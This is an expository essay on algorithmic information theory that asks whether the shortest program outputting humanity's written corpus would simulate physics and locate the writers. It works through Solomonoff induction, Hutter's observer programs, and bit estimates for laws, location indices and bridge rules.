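# Whether the shortest program that outputs human text simulates the physical world

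## What does a universal predictor do with a text?

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical model of ideal prediction that the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1960. It predicts the next symbol in a sequence by combining the predictions of every computer program that could have produced the sequence so far, giving shorter programs more weight. The model belongs to algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in a single object by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. No computer can carry out the procedure exactly, but researchers use it as a standard for how much a reasoner could in principle infer from data.

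Human writing was among the intended uses of universal prediction from the start. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, quote the opening of the 1960 report, which gives "a passage of English text" as an example of a sequence to describe. Writers are physical beings, and the laws of physics may fit into a fairly short program. One argument therefore holds that the best explanation of a very large body of writing is a program that runs those laws, finds the writers in the simulated world and reads off what they wrote. The rival view is that regularities in the text itself, with a few special routines added, describe it in fewer bits. Both are claims about program length, so their terms need exact definitions first.

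### Programs and their weights

A universal machine is a computer that can imitate any other computer when given a description of it. An ordinary laptop would qualify if its memory could grow without limit. The reference machine is the universal machine, or programming language, used to measure program length.

The theory requires self-delimiting programs. The machine reads a program bit by bit and must stop at its last bit without an end marker, so no complete program can be the beginning of a longer one. Bédard (2025) explains the reason for this requirement in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*. Suppose every program of L bits has the weight 2^(−L), which is the chance that L coin flips spell out that program. If no program begins another, the weights add up to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality) and can serve as probabilities. Without the restriction, the sum can be infinite.

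A description length of a string x is the number of bits in a program that outputs x exactly. The shortest description length is the string's Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x). By the invariance theorem, changing the reference machine changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x, though that constant may be large.

Solomonoff's predictor does not stop at the shortest program. It uses the mixture

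M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where each program counts only up to the bit at which x is complete. M(x) is the probability that the machine, fed with coin flips, prints x and then possibly something more. To forecast, the universal predictor divides: the probability that y comes next after x is M(xy)/M(x). Programs whose output departs from x drop out, and the survivors keep their relative weights. A program that is n bits longer than another counts 2^(−n) as much, as Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, note. Ten extra bits cost a factor of about a thousand.

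### Pi, coin flips and residual bits

A short program can output the first million binary digits of π. If a program for computing π takes, say, 500 bits on the reference machine, a few dozen more bits are enough to specify where to stop. A string of a million coin flips almost certainly has no such short program, because there are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits. Fewer than one string in a thousand can therefore shrink by more than ten bits, so the shortest program for the flips very probably just contains them.

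The binary digits of π and the record of coin flips look much the same. *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (Hutter, 2010) mentions the conjecture that π is a normal number, which means that every block of a given length appears equally often in the long run. If the conjecture is true, a program that predicts each bit from the frequencies of earlier blocks will do no better on π than on the coin flips. Block frequencies can give no sign that a short program generated a string. Whether human text resembles π in this respect is a separate question, and much of the dispute depends on it.

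A string can also alternate the two, with digits of π at the even positions and coin flips at the odd ones. (Gács and Vitányi use an infinite version of this string.) A sensible program computes π for the even positions and assigns probability 1/2 to each value at the odd ones, so it gives the actual string a probability of 2^(−500,000). Probabilities like this can be converted into exact descriptions, because an outcome of probability P can have a codeword of about −log₂ P bits. Conversely, any set of self-delimiting codewords defines a set of probabilities. Bédard illustrates this with an eight-horse race in which the chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for each of the last four horses, 1/64. Codewords of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 6 bits report the winner in 2 bits on average, whereas codewords of equal length take 3.

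Applied to the alternating string, such a code spends nothing on the digits of π and one bit on every flip. The description comes to roughly 500 bits of program and 500,000 residual bits, the bits still needed to pick out the actual string from those the program allows. This is a two-part code:

total length = length of the program − log₂ (probability the program gives to the data).

*Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Vitányi and Li, 1999) studies the rule of choosing the hypothesis that makes this kind of total smallest. In one example, all but one of n data points lie exactly on a parabola, and each number is stored to d bits. Describing the data with the parabola takes 5d bits, 3d for its coefficients and 2d for the stray point. A curve of high degree that passes through every point takes nd bits, as does a straight line through two of the points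 together with a list of the rest. With more than five points, the parabola gives the shortest description of the three. A hypothesis adds a fixed number of bits to the description, while the number of bits it saves grows with the data.

Appending the residual bits to the program turns a probabilistic hypothesis into a family of deterministic programs that start the same way and differ only in the appended bits. Rathmanner and Hutter report that a mixture over deterministic programs and a mixture over probabilistic hypotheses agree up to a constant factor. Saying that a program "gives the text a probability" is therefore harmless.

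### What the convergence bound promises

Suppose that a text comes from a source that gives every possible next character a definite, computable probability. Call this distribution μ, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that computes it. The mixture contains that program, so M(x) cannot fall below 2^(−K(μ)) times μ(x). In bits:

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ).

The universal predictor M needs at most K(μ) more bits to encode a text of any length than a predictor that uses the true source μ from the start. Solomonoff's convergence bound follows from this inequality. *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2005) states the bound in terms of the squared difference between the probabilities that M and μ assign to each possible next character. Summed over all characters and all positions in the text, these squared differences have an expected total of at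 most K(μ) · ln 2, up to an additive constant.

Ignoring that constant, if the source takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total squared error is at most 693, even for an endless text. The two forecasts differ by more than 0.1 (measured as the square root of the squared error summed over characters) at no more than 69,300 positions on average. The bound does not determine where those positions fall. For a deterministic source, *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives a simpler bound: the probabilities that the predictor assigns to wrong symbols add up to at most K(μ) · ln 2. For the 500-bit π program, this limit is about 350 over all the digits of π.

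This is a strong guarantee of accurate prediction, but it has two conditions. The source must have a computable distribution, and Gács and Vitányi point out that there is otherwise no bound. The text must also be long enough for the complexity of its source. The squared error at a single position can never exceed 2, so the total over n characters can never exceed 2n, and the bound is uninformative unless K(μ) · ln 2 is smaller than 2n.

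The bound only compares probabilities, so a program can satisfy it without representing the source accurately. Vitányi and Li go further, showing that their method for picking a single hypothesis can return a simple false one in place of a complex true one. If a fair coin happens to land tails n times in a row, for example, the shortest description is that of a coin that never lands heads. They accept this result, writing that for ideal minimum description length "there are only data and no true hypothesis". Good predictions of human text would not, on their own, be evidence that anything inside the predictor resembles a physical world.

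### Human text and simulation, provisionally

Here, "human text" means the corpus, the body of writing that people have produced, put in a fixed order and encoded in a fixed character code as a single string of n characters. The corpus is finite, which matters because the theorems are strongest for infinite sequences.

In a 2010 paper, Hutter treats a deterministic physical theory, together with its initial conditions, as a compact representation of a string of observations, and a stochastic theory as a probability distribution over such strings. He also requires a theory to specify where in its world the observer is. His extreme case is the string 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on, all the binary numbers written one after another. A tiny program prints this string, which contains every finite string, including the corpus. But specifying where the corpus begins takes about as many bits as the corpus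 itself, so this method doesn't compress it.

A world program computes the history of a physical universe, or a probability distribution over such histories, from laws and a starting state. It simulates the physical world in the sense used here if it also derives its characters from that history. To do so, it needs a location index, the bits that specify where and when the text occurs in the simulated world, and a bridge rule that turns the physical states there into characters. A text-level program predicts characters from patterns in earlier characters and computes no physical history. A stricter definition of simulating the physical world could also require that the simulated world be ours, not just one that contains the same text.

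A natural way to compare world programs with text-level programs is by their excess, which is the number of bits by which a program's total description of the corpus exceeds the residual bits of the true physical distribution. If a world program has the physics right, its excess is the fixed number of bits needed to specify the program. A text-level program may need far fewer bits to specify, but its excess grows a little, on average, at every position where its probabilities are wrong.

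### The shortest program and the heaviest programs

People often confuse two questions: what the single shortest program that outputs the corpus does, and which programs hold most of the predictor's posterior weight. Posterior weight is what remains after the predictor discards every program that contradicts the corpus. For a hypothesis ν, this weight is 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x)/M(x), so it halves with every extra bit of total description length.

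The answers could well agree. For programs that print x and then halt, Bédard proves the coding theorem, which says that all of them together weigh at most a constant times as much as the shortest one. For programs that may go on printing, Gács and Vitányi give a looser relation. If the shortest program whose output begins with x has L bits, then −log₂ M(x) lies between L − 2 log₂ L and L. For a program of a billion bits, the gap is at most 60 bits, a negligible fraction of the length. But a gap of that size could mean that the shortest program holds as little as 1/2^60 of the total weight.

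If one world program is the shortest, but 2^20 text-level programs are each only ten bits longer, the text-level programs together have about a thousand times its weight. The proof of the coding theorem turns any such group into a new short program, which runs every possible program in rotation and picks out x by an address about −log₂ of the group's combined weight in bits. Whether this new program is shorter than the others depends on the theorem's additive constant, but it would be hard to classify because it runs both world programs and text-level programs.

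Hutter's 2005 paper shows that the choice between the shortest program and the full mixture can also affect forecasts. When the source is noisy, prediction from the shortest program alone can fail where the mixture succeeds. Hutter does not suggest that this happens with sequences found in practice, and Vitányi and Li find the shortest program good enough in the overwhelming majority of cases. For a corpus full of chance events, it still seems wise to distinguish the shortest program from the mixture.

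Neither K nor M can be computed exactly for every string. Suppose that some program could compute K for every string. A second program could then use it to search for the first string whose complexity exceeds some large number B, and print that string. Stating B takes about 2 log₂ B bits and the rest of the second program has a fixed size, so for large B the whole program is shorter than B bits. This is a contradiction, because no program that short can print a string whose complexity exceeds B. A computer can approximate M(x) from below, but it cannot calculate how far each approximation is from the true value.

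Anyone who can exhibit a program that outputs the corpus has an upper bound on K. Lower bounds are harder to prove, because a theorem of Gregory Chaitin limits what a system of axioms can prove about complexity to roughly the complexity of the system itself. Bédard supposes, as an example, that the standard axioms of mathematics have a complexity of 5,000 bits. The great majority of 6,000-bit strings would then be more complex than that, but the axioms could not prove it of any of them. Nor could they prove that the corpus needs even 5,001 bits, although it would be absurd to expect a shorter program to output it. The two sides therefore propose programs and estimate their lengths, but a program that neither has thought of might be shorter than both.

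## Why might the shortest program for human text run a simulation of physics?

The argument for the world program is that, over enough text, the growing excess of any text-level program overtakes the world program's fixed cost, which is the bits for the laws, the starting state, the location index and the bridge rule. The argument has five premises:

1. The laws of physics and the starting state of the universe fit into a short program.
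2. Writers are physical systems, so a program that computes the history of their world, or a probability distribution over such histories, also computes what they write.
3. A short rule can find the writing in that history and turn it into characters.
4. None of these costs grows with the corpus.
5. A program that leaves out the causes of the text keeps losing bits, on average, for as long as the text goes on.

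Let F be the fixed cost of the world program. Suppose that a text-level program has a length of c bits and loses d bits per character, on average, compared with the true physical distribution. Over a corpus of n characters, the excess of the world program is F and the excess of the text-level program is c + dn. The world program gives the shorter description if

F < c + dn.

Both programs need the residual bits of the true distribution, so these bits don't affect which program is shorter. Similarly, when Hutter compares theories, he leaves out observations that none of them predicts, because these add the same number of bits to each theory.

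The inequality has to hold for every text-level program, including those with dictionaries, grammars and routines for arithmetic. These parts increase c and reduce d. It is therefore fairly easy to show that a simple text-level program is longer than one that simulates physics, but much harder to show this for all text-level programs.

The premise that the program's overhead is fixed also depends on how the corpus is stored. If one data centre holds a complete copy, the program needs only one location index to find all of it. If it had to find every letter and notebook separately, the number of bits needed to specify locations would grow with the number of documents.

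Nobody has yet written down a complete set of physical laws. *Introducing the Computable Universe* (2012), which opens a collection of essays on the idea that nature computes, remarks that we have laws and programs for almost everything but no single theory that includes all the others. It also discusses the view that a computer simulating the universe would need to be as large as the universe. Such a computer would be very hard to build, but its size doesn't affect description length, which counts the program's bits and not the memory or time it uses.

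### From computable universes to observers

In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (1997), Jürgen Schmidhuber applied universal prediction to whole universes, more than a decade before Hutter's paper. He assumed that time passes in discrete steps and that a finite number of bits describes a universe's state at each step. The history of a universe is then a string that lists its states in order, starting with the big bang. A program can produce this string from the first state and a rule for computing each state from the one before. Chance events require extra bits, but the laws still compress the history because the program can give shorter codewords to more probable next states.

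Schmidhuber concluded that a short program probably runs our universe. Our history could have been much noisier, but so far it is regular enough for a fairly short program to have produced it, and the universal predictor gives most weight to the shortest programs that fit. This is an early form of the premise that the laws of physics are short. He based it on the regularity we observe and did not count the bits in any actual theory.

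The same paper describes an even shorter program, one that runs every computable universe. It executes one instruction of the first possible program at every second step, one instruction of the next program at every second remaining step, and so on, so it eventually reaches every step of every computable universe. This program can be much shorter than one that runs a particular universe with its particular chance events, which might suggest that simulating physics adds almost nothing to the length of a program for human text.

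The saving disappears when the output has to be a specific text. Schmidhuber imagines a "Great Programmer" who runs all these universes but need not be able to recognise the life that appears in them. A program for the corpus has to pick out our universe and the writing within it, and the bits that do this add to its length, just as they do when picking out part of the string of all the binary numbers.

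Three years later, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber came closer to the problem of the observer by asking how probable it is that you live in a particular universe x, given that you exist. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, the answer is proportional to the prior probability of x, provided that x contains you. Universes with short programs therefore come out far more probable than others. But the calculation only tests whether a universe contains you, and this test adds no bits, whether you are easy to find or occupy an obscure corner.

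Participants in an online discussion of theories in which "everything exists" considered the extra program length needed to locate an observer. Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, combined the universal distribution with an assumption about which observer one should expect to be. *Summary of UDASSA* credits Wei Dai, Schmidhuber and Max Tegmark, among others, with the ideas behind this combination. A related text, *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, describes a "locating program" that finds an observer inside a universe. According to this text, the program is small in a simple universe but enormous in one that splits at every quantum event, an objection it attributes to Dai. Predicting what one observer sees can therefore take a long program even if the universe's laws are very short.

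Hutter turned this cost into a rule for choosing between theories. His complete theory is a pair of programs. The program q computes a universe, and the program s takes that universe as input and outputs what a particular observer in it observes. Among the pairs that reproduce all past observations exactly, Hutter selects the one with the smallest total,

Length(q) + Length(s).

He uses a video camera as the observer to avoid arguments about human perception. The program s contains the camera's location, its orientation and what it can record. If the universe is computable, such a program must exist, because filming happens inside the universe and is therefore computable too.

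The argument about text requires s to be short, but s could exist and still be as long as the data. Hutter estimates that finding one person in our universe takes only about a hundred bits, but his premise that the universe is computable does not guarantee a figure that low.

The rule also applies to the program that runs all universes. To use that program for prediction, s has to include q to specify which universe to read, which makes the total a constant number of bits longer than that of the original pair.

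Hutter's observation string covers an observer's entire experience, including books the observer has read. His principle can be applied to human text by replacing this string with the corpus. The program s then consists of the location index and the bridge rule. A text-level program also fits the scheme. It is a very unusual q that outputs the text itself, so s does almost nothing.

### The price of moving the Earth

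Hutter illustrates the trade-off between the complexity of q and s with models of the planets. The data are all the astronomical tables available in 1600, which give positions as seen from the Earth. In the geocentric model, the other bodies move around the Earth, so its predictions match the tables almost directly and s is simple. But q is complicated because the planets follow combinations of circles, each with its own parameters. In the heliocentric model, the planets move around the Sun, so q is simpler, but s has to convert every position into the view from a moving Earth.

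If both models predicted the tables perfectly, the heliocentric model would be better exactly when

Length(q_G) − Length(q_H) > Length(s_H) − Length(s_G),

where G and H stand for geocentric and heliocentric. Some invented numbers show how this works. Let the geocentric model take 5,000 bits for q and 200 for s, and the heliocentric model 3,000 for q and 1,000 for s. The heliocentric model saves 2,000 bits on the world and spends 800 more on the link to observation, so it wins by 1,200. If the conversion took 2,500 bits instead of 1,000, the heliocentric model would lose by 300.

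Accuracy can reverse that result, because Hutter counts the corrections for a theory's wrong predictions as part of its length. If the geocentric model needed one more bit of correction per table entry than its rival, it would lose its 300-bit lead after 300 entries. According to Hutter, Copernicus's heliocentric model was simpler than the geocentric one but at first predicted no better. Kepler's refinements then made it more accurate, and an advantage in accuracy grows with the number of observations. The argument about text relies on the same kind of growth.

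According to Hutter, each time the known world has grown, people have needed more bits to specify their place in it but have gained a better model of it. A young child who believes that it is the centre of the world needs no bits to specify where it is. Once it learns that it is one person among billions, it has to specify which one, but it can model everybody else much better. A program that outputs human text by simulating the world makes the same tradeoff, since it has to locate the writers, who are small objects in a very large universe.

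The planetary example, however, supports only a hybrid program, which computes a small piece of physical history and leaves everything else to rules about text. A program that computes Kepler's ellipses and prints a table goes straight from the position of Mars to the digits, using a rule for laying out tables. It doesn't simulate the astronomer or the astronomer's eyes, instruments or ink. A program that simulated the whole world would include the astronomer, which might let it predict copying errors, but it would need much more than a change of coordinates to find the digits.

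Hutter gives a reason to expect such pieces to merge. When two theories share common foundations, a single program for both is nearly always shorter than two separate programs. Planetary tables, tide tables and chemical handbooks all depend on the same physics, so a program that predicts all of them might save bits by storing that physics once. It would still have to specify the details of each system, such as the shape of a harbour. It could list those details and remain a hybrid, or it could obtain them by simulating the universe from its beginning, which would make it close to a world program. The shortest program would use whichever method took fewer bits.

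### How the argument reached text

The question moved from universes to writing with language models, which are programs trained on a very large amount of human writing to assign probabilities to the next piece of a text. One argument that such programs could exceed the abilities of the writers, contrary to what some people expected, is that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. A writer can multiply two large prime numbers and write the product followed by the two factors, but a predictor that has seen only the product must factor it. A writer can also easily invent a nonsense word, but predicting that word takes detailed information about the writer. Similarly, it is harder to predict a writer's mistakes than to make them.

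The reply is right that the task is hard, but its examples call for very different kinds of program. The prime numbers require no physics, because a text-level program can include a short factoring routine that finds both factors, given unlimited computing time. The results section of a scientific paper is a better reason to simulate physics, since a program with the right laws could compute some measurements before reading them. The nonsense word depends on the state of one brain at one moment. Simulating the writer might help predict it if the physical history determines that state closely enough, but a good model of the writer's habits might provide most of the same benefit.

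Another line of thought is that a language model is a "simulator", comparable to the laws of physics. The model can generate text by repeatedly choosing a next piece according to its probabilities and adding it to the text. The text then develops under a fixed rule, as a physical system develops under its laws. People and events appear in the text and disappear while the rule stays the same.

But the state that this simulator updates is the text so far. That state need not contain particles, places or anything else outside the text, so the simulator is a text-level program under the definitions used here, however well it predicts. The comparison also includes a stronger claim, that a perfect rule for text would capture how the world behaves under different conditions. One difficulty is that a text omits most of the conditions that led to its next word, such as what the writer had just seen,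 so several different sets of laws could predict the same text equally well.

A more formal argument starts from the premise that modelling is transitive: if X models Y and Y models Z, then X models Z. Human language models the world, since people write "dogs are mammals" more often than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals. Language models model human language, so they would also model the world.

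Whether the inference is valid depends on what "models" means. If it means "predicts better than chance", the inference is invalid, because modelling in this sense is not transitive. Suppose a text reports the results of two unrelated series of coin flips, one in London and one in Paris. A program that stores only the London results predicts the text better than chance, and the text predicts the Paris results very well, but the program carries no information about the Paris results. Similarly, a program could predict spelling and grammar very well and carry almost no information about dogs.

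If "models" means "contains all the information in", the inference works, because any fact that can be computed from the corpus can also be computed from a program that outputs the corpus, with a fixed number of extra bits to run that program. But this conclusion is too weak to be interesting, because it is equally true of a program that stores the corpus character by character and simulates nothing.

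To simulate the world, a program must compute the process by which the world changes. Language does not model the world in that sense. The sentence "dogs are mammals" reports a fact about dogs without computing their evolution. So the argument that a program models the world because it models language, and language models the world, doesn't show that the program simulates physical history.

### Three claims about the program

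The weakest claim is that the shortest program encodes facts about the world. Here, encoding a fact means representing it once and using it to predict many passages, so mere storage doesn't count. Suppose that representing the fact that dogs are mammals takes 60 bits and saves a tenth of a bit in each relevant passage. Including the fact makes the program shorter if the corpus has more than 600 such passages. The claim requires only a mild version of the premise about causes, that leaving out some facts takes more bits than including them. It doesn't require short fundamental laws or a way of finding writers, so even someone who expects the shortest program to work at the level of text can accept it.

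A stronger claim is that the program contains laws of physics and uses them to predict text. Printing Newton's equations as part of a textbook would not count. The claim requires the laws to be short compared with the bits they save on texts such as eclipse tables and reports of experiments. They need not be fundamental laws, since Kepler's ellipses would do. The claim also doesn't depend on human thought following physical laws, because the motion of the Moon would help to predict tide tables either way.

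The strongest claim is that the program simulates a physical history, locates the writers in it and derives the characters of the text from that history. This claim requires all five premises. If physics does not fix even the probabilities of what people write, the simulation cannot supply the right probabilities. If the rule for finding and reading the writing is very long, or grows with the corpus, the program may never be shorter than one that does not simulate physics. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* includes the question of what the theory implies about whether we live in a universe that runs on physics.

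Evidence for the weaker claims can count against the strongest one. The premise about causes is most convincing when the alternative is a program that only counts letters and words, because such a program needs extra bits wherever the text depends on its subject. But a text-level program can also include facts about the world, a factoring routine, Kepler's ellipses and rough models of how different people write. Each useful addition reduces the loss per character, and none requires a location index or a simulation of the whole universe. The world program then has to make up for its fixed length by saving bits on the regularities that the extended program still misses.

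## How many bits do the laws, the writer's location and the reading of the text cost?

Rough estimates exist for two parts of a world program's fixed length, the laws of physics and the location index. The starting state and the bridge rule are harder to estimate, and the bridge rule may well be the longest part.

### Laws in ten pages

Physicists' best theory of matter is the Standard Model, which covers every known phenomenon except gravity. Hutter estimates the length of a program for it by starting from the formulas. The Standard Model and gravity fit on one line in compact notation, and some twenty constants, mostly masses and the strengths of forces, bring this to about a page. A second page explains the symbols and operations, and a third builds up the mathematics they rely on, such as sets and complex numbers.

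Turning these three pages of formal logic into a program takes more space. Hutter allows ten pages in total for a simulation written in C, which is about 20,000 one-byte characters, or 160,000 bits. He conjectures that the shortest program might be a tenth as long, or 16,000 bits, and describes all these numbers as a quick rule-of-thumb guess.

One programmer in an online discussion of the same question reported writing a simple simulation of the strong nuclear force in a few hundred lines. At 40 characters per line, 300 lines would be 12,000 bytes, close to Hutter's figure. But the strong force is one of the easier parts of the Standard Model to simulate. The usual method replaces continuous space with a grid of points, and physicists have long had trouble applying it to the weak nuclear force, which acts differently on left-handed and right-handed particles.

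*Complexity and Intelligence*, an essay on what algorithmic complexity implies for self-improving machines, gives a much lower figure for the complexity of the entire universe: "500 bits, or whatever the size of the true laws of physics" is when written on paper. The essay offers no calculation, and the number looks like a placeholder. 500 bits is only 62 one-byte characters. At 20 to 30 bits each, twenty constants would take 400 to 600 bits, leaving little or nothing for the equations, so the figure could be right only if the constants follow from something simpler. One reader guessed that it counts the possible universes of string theory, a candidate for unifying gravity with the other forces, but a program that picks one of those universes also has to contain string theory.

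How precisely the program must state a constant depends on the amount of data. For models whose predictions change smoothly with a parameter, Hutter gives the required precision as about ½ log₂ n bits for n observations. If each character of a corpus of 10^12 characters is one observation, that comes to 20 bits per constant, or 400 bits for twenty. This contradicts the premise that the world program's overhead is independent of the corpus, but the effect is small, since doubling the corpus adds half a bit per constant, or ten bits in all. It is uncertain whether the formula applies to a whole simulated history, because the text in that history is unlikely to change smoothly with a constant such as the mass of a quark.

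Hutter says that the combined axioms in the ten pages are probably inconsistent with each other, and that it isn't clear how to turn them into a program. String theory might resolve the inconsistency, but he expects it to need about the same length. It is more elegant than the Standard Model, but it has to specify how its extra dimensions of space are curled up. If he is right, a consistent theory won't change the total much, but nobody can check its length until someone finds it.

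Continuous quantities are less of a problem. *Complexity and Intelligence* suggests calculating them to an enormous number of digits if the universe is not discrete. This is legitimate when computing time doesn't count, since a very short expression can specify such a number.

The starting state could take far more bits to specify than the laws. A program that listed the position of every atom in the observable universe, roughly 10^80 of them, would need more than 10^80 bits, which is more than it could save on any corpus. Such a list may be unnecessary, because the early universe contained no atoms and was very nearly uniform, and a short rule may be enough to describe a uniform state. The small irregularities that grew into galaxies would then count as chance events, which would take additional bits to specify.

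### An address in space and time

To locate a person, Hutter first sorts the stars by formation date, which the simulation supplies. He takes the current number of stars to be 10^11 × 10^11 and triples it to include earlier generations. Specifying the Sun's place in this list takes log₂(3 × 10^22), or about 75 bits. Picking out the Earth among eight planets takes 3 bits, and picking out one person among 7 billion takes 33, so the total is 111 bits. If 100 billion people have ever lived, including the dead raises the 33 bits to 37.

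This index is short because its length grows only with the logarithm of the number of items listed. But the program has to make the list first, which requires definitions of a star, a planet and a person in terms of physical states. The definition of a star might be fairly short, since a star is a ball of gas in which nuclei fuse. It is much less clear how to define a person in terms of quantum fields, the basic quantities of the Standard Model. Hutter's 111 bits don't include any of these definitions.

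The program can avoid the definitions by using coordinates. Hutter says that these take more bits than the index, though still very few, and does not give a number. It is easy to calculate one. The Planck length, about 1.6 × 10^(−35) metres, is the scale at which current theories of space are expected to fail. The observable universe is about 8.8 × 10^26 metres across, or 5.4 × 10^61 Planck lengths, so each of the three coordinates in space takes log₂(5.4 × 10^61), which rounds up to 206 bits. The age of the universe is about 8.1 × 10^60 units of Planck time, so the time takes 203 bits. The address of a single point is therefore

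3 × 206 + 203 = 821 bits.

Few purposes require such precision. An address to the nearest nanometre and the nearest second takes 3 × 120 + 59 = 419 bits, plus a few to specify the size of the grid. The whole universe may be much larger than the part we can observe, but a universe a thousand times wider in every direction would add only 30 bits to the address.

These numbers may seem to conflict with the well-known point that a part can be more complex than the whole. Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity* illustrates this with the Mandelbrot set, an intricate shape that comes from a very simple equation. A program that draws only one small piece of the set needs both the equation and the location of the piece. Similarly, a program that prints only the Earth has to be longer than one that prints everything the laws produce. *Complexity and Intelligence* estimates that finding the Earth takes about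 as much information as listing the positions of all its atoms.

Hutter's figure of 78 bits for locating the Earth is compatible with that estimate because he sets random events aside. The essay's universe contains every branch of quantum history, so the address has to specify a branch as well as a place. A position in space and time takes few bits to specify, even in the whole universe. If locating the Earth takes a very large number of bits, most of them specify the outcomes of random events.

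The same reasoning about addresses appears in UDASSA, a theory that Finney summed up as the universal distribution plus an assumption about observers. UDASSA treats each observer-moment, a snapshot of someone's experience, as a pattern of information. In *Summary of UDASSA*, the measure of such a pattern is its probability under the universal distribution. *Problems with the Universal Distribution* describes a version in which a universe contributes more to this measure if the observer-moment takes up a larger fraction of that universe's resources.

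Extra copies of a text have a similar effect. If there are a thousand identical copies, a thousand different addresses work equally well. Together they have about the same weight as a single address ten bits shorter.

*Problems with the Universal Distribution* also includes the guess that running a universe and then finding the observer in it is the shortest way to generate such a complicated pattern. That is plausible if the alternative is to list the pattern bit by bit, but much less certain if the alternative can be any program, including one that exploits regularities without simulating a universe.

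### Connecting physical states to observations

An address specifies a region of particles and fields, and the program must still extract characters from it. A toy example shows what this extraction involves and how the bits it needs can trade off against those needed for the laws.

Suppose a predictor receives colours in groups of four. The first group is cyan, yellow, yellow, magenta, and the second is cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow. After two more groups, it has to predict the fifth. One kind of explanation is that the colours come from a small physical world, a three-by-three grid of black, white or grey tiles. The observer is the middle tile. Each group of colours gives the states of the tiles to the observer's south, west, north and east, in that order, and fixed laws determine how the tiles change from one moment to the next.

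Hypothesis A has a simple bridge rule, in which black tiles produce cyan, white tiles yellow and grey tiles magenta. Its laws are more complicated. Adjacent grey and white tiles swap shades, but a white tile between another white tile and a grey one turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it also touches a third.

Hypothesis B keeps only the first of these laws, so grey and white tiles swap and nothing else changes. This leaves some of the cyan unexplained, so Hypothesis B adds to the bridge rule that a grey tile to the north produces cyan instead of magenta. Both hypotheses fit all the colours so far, but they predict different colours next.

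The universal predictor would compare their total lengths. Hypothesis A has three extra clauses in its laws, and hypothesis B has one extra clause in its bridge rule. If each clause took ten bits, B would be 20 bits shorter and would have about a million times the weight of A. If B's clause about northern tiles took 40 bits instead, A would be ten bits shorter. The predictor counts bits of physics and bits of bridge rule equally, so it can give more weight to a hypothesis with more complicated laws if those laws make the observations easier to read off.

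The trade-off between a simple world and a simple bridge rule has absurd extremes. With a sufficiently complicated bridge rule, one could claim that the universe is a single apricot and that each of its atoms has a separate link to some part of a complex experience. With the simplest possible bridge rule, the physical world would consist of objects shaped exactly like the observations. For human text, that world would be made of characters, so the program would in effect be a text-level program. The case for a world program is that the best compromise is far from both extremes and combines real physical laws with a bridge rule of moderate length.

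Text, like the output of a camera, is hard for a physical theory to predict because it is not an especially natural sequence from the standpoint of fundamental physics. To generate a camera's output, a program has to specify how the camera works, where it is and how it moves. Even a physically natural sensor would be hard to pick out among so many others. The state of one cell in a simple grid world, read at regular intervals, would be a much more natural output. Inhabitants of a simulated world might try to tamper with the predictor through such simple outputs, but people don't store their writing in them.

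### Many writers or one stored copy

The most direct way to read human text out of a simulated world is to find each writer. At 37 bits per person, the indices of ten million writers take 370 million bits, or about 46 megabytes. Describing the writers as an unordered set reduces this to about 150 million bits. But an index of people doesn't specify when each of them wrote or where to find the text.

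An alternative is to find each document. Take a layer ten kilometres thick around the Earth's surface. A position within it, to the nearest millimetre, takes about 92 bits, and a time within the last 5,000 years, to the nearest second, takes about 37. If a document has 10,000 characters, its address of roughly 130 bits adds 0.013 bits per character. This is small, but it never stops growing. If the addresses take a bits per character, the condition for the world program to be shorter becomes

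F + an < c + dn,

where F is the fixed cost of the world program without these addresses, c the length of the text-level program and d its loss per character. If a is larger than d, adding more text only makes the world program's position worse.

The program would also need rules for reading ink, chalk, wax and keystrokes, in many scripts and in bad handwriting. It could avoid nearly all of these rules by reading a single stored copy of the text, because people in the simulated world have already collected, transcribed and ordered the documents. The program then only has to compute their history and read the copy.

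*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a paper on the safe use of language models, describes the whole process that turns the world into a model's training data as a kind of camera. The process includes what people put on the internet, how programs collect and filter it, and how they split it into the short units that the model predicts.

A program that started from the writers would have to contain every step of collecting and filtering their text. But if the finished file exists somewhere, the simulated world already contains the computers that carried out those steps, so the program doesn't have to state their rules separately. This makes the corpus of an actual language model a better candidate for a world program than an imaginary collection of everything people have ever written. No single file contains that collection, so a program for it would have to join several sources and remove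 duplicates, and every exception would take more bits.

The program needs separate instructions to read a stored copy of the text. These specify which physical quantity carries the bits, such as electric charge or magnetisation, and what level separates a 0 from a 1. They also specify the order in which to read the memory cells, the code that turns bits into characters, and where the file begins and ends.

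In an ideal case, the copy occupies a perfectly regular block of memory cells, with one bit in each cell, and already uses the character code of the corpus. Three angles give the orientation of the block, at 30 bits each. The spacing of the cells takes 40 bits for each of three directions, and the number of cells in a row and of rows in a layer takes 30 bits each. The size of the region to examine in each cell and the threshold between 0 and 1 take 20 bits each, and the length of the file takes 50. These rough guesses add up to 360 bits. The code that uses these parameters might take a few thousand more.

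Files in real storage are harder to read because disks and memory chips add error-correcting codes, scatter the pieces of a file and keep tables of where they are. If the file is compressed, the bridge rule must include the decompression routine, and if it is encrypted, the key. A key of 1,024 bits would be longer than the Planck-scale address. But the program can use any copy from any time in the history, so the shortest program would use the one that takes the fewest bits to read. Instead of a stored copy, it could even read the voltage in one wire while a computer sends the file, if tracking the wire on a moving Earth and decoding the signal took fewer bits.

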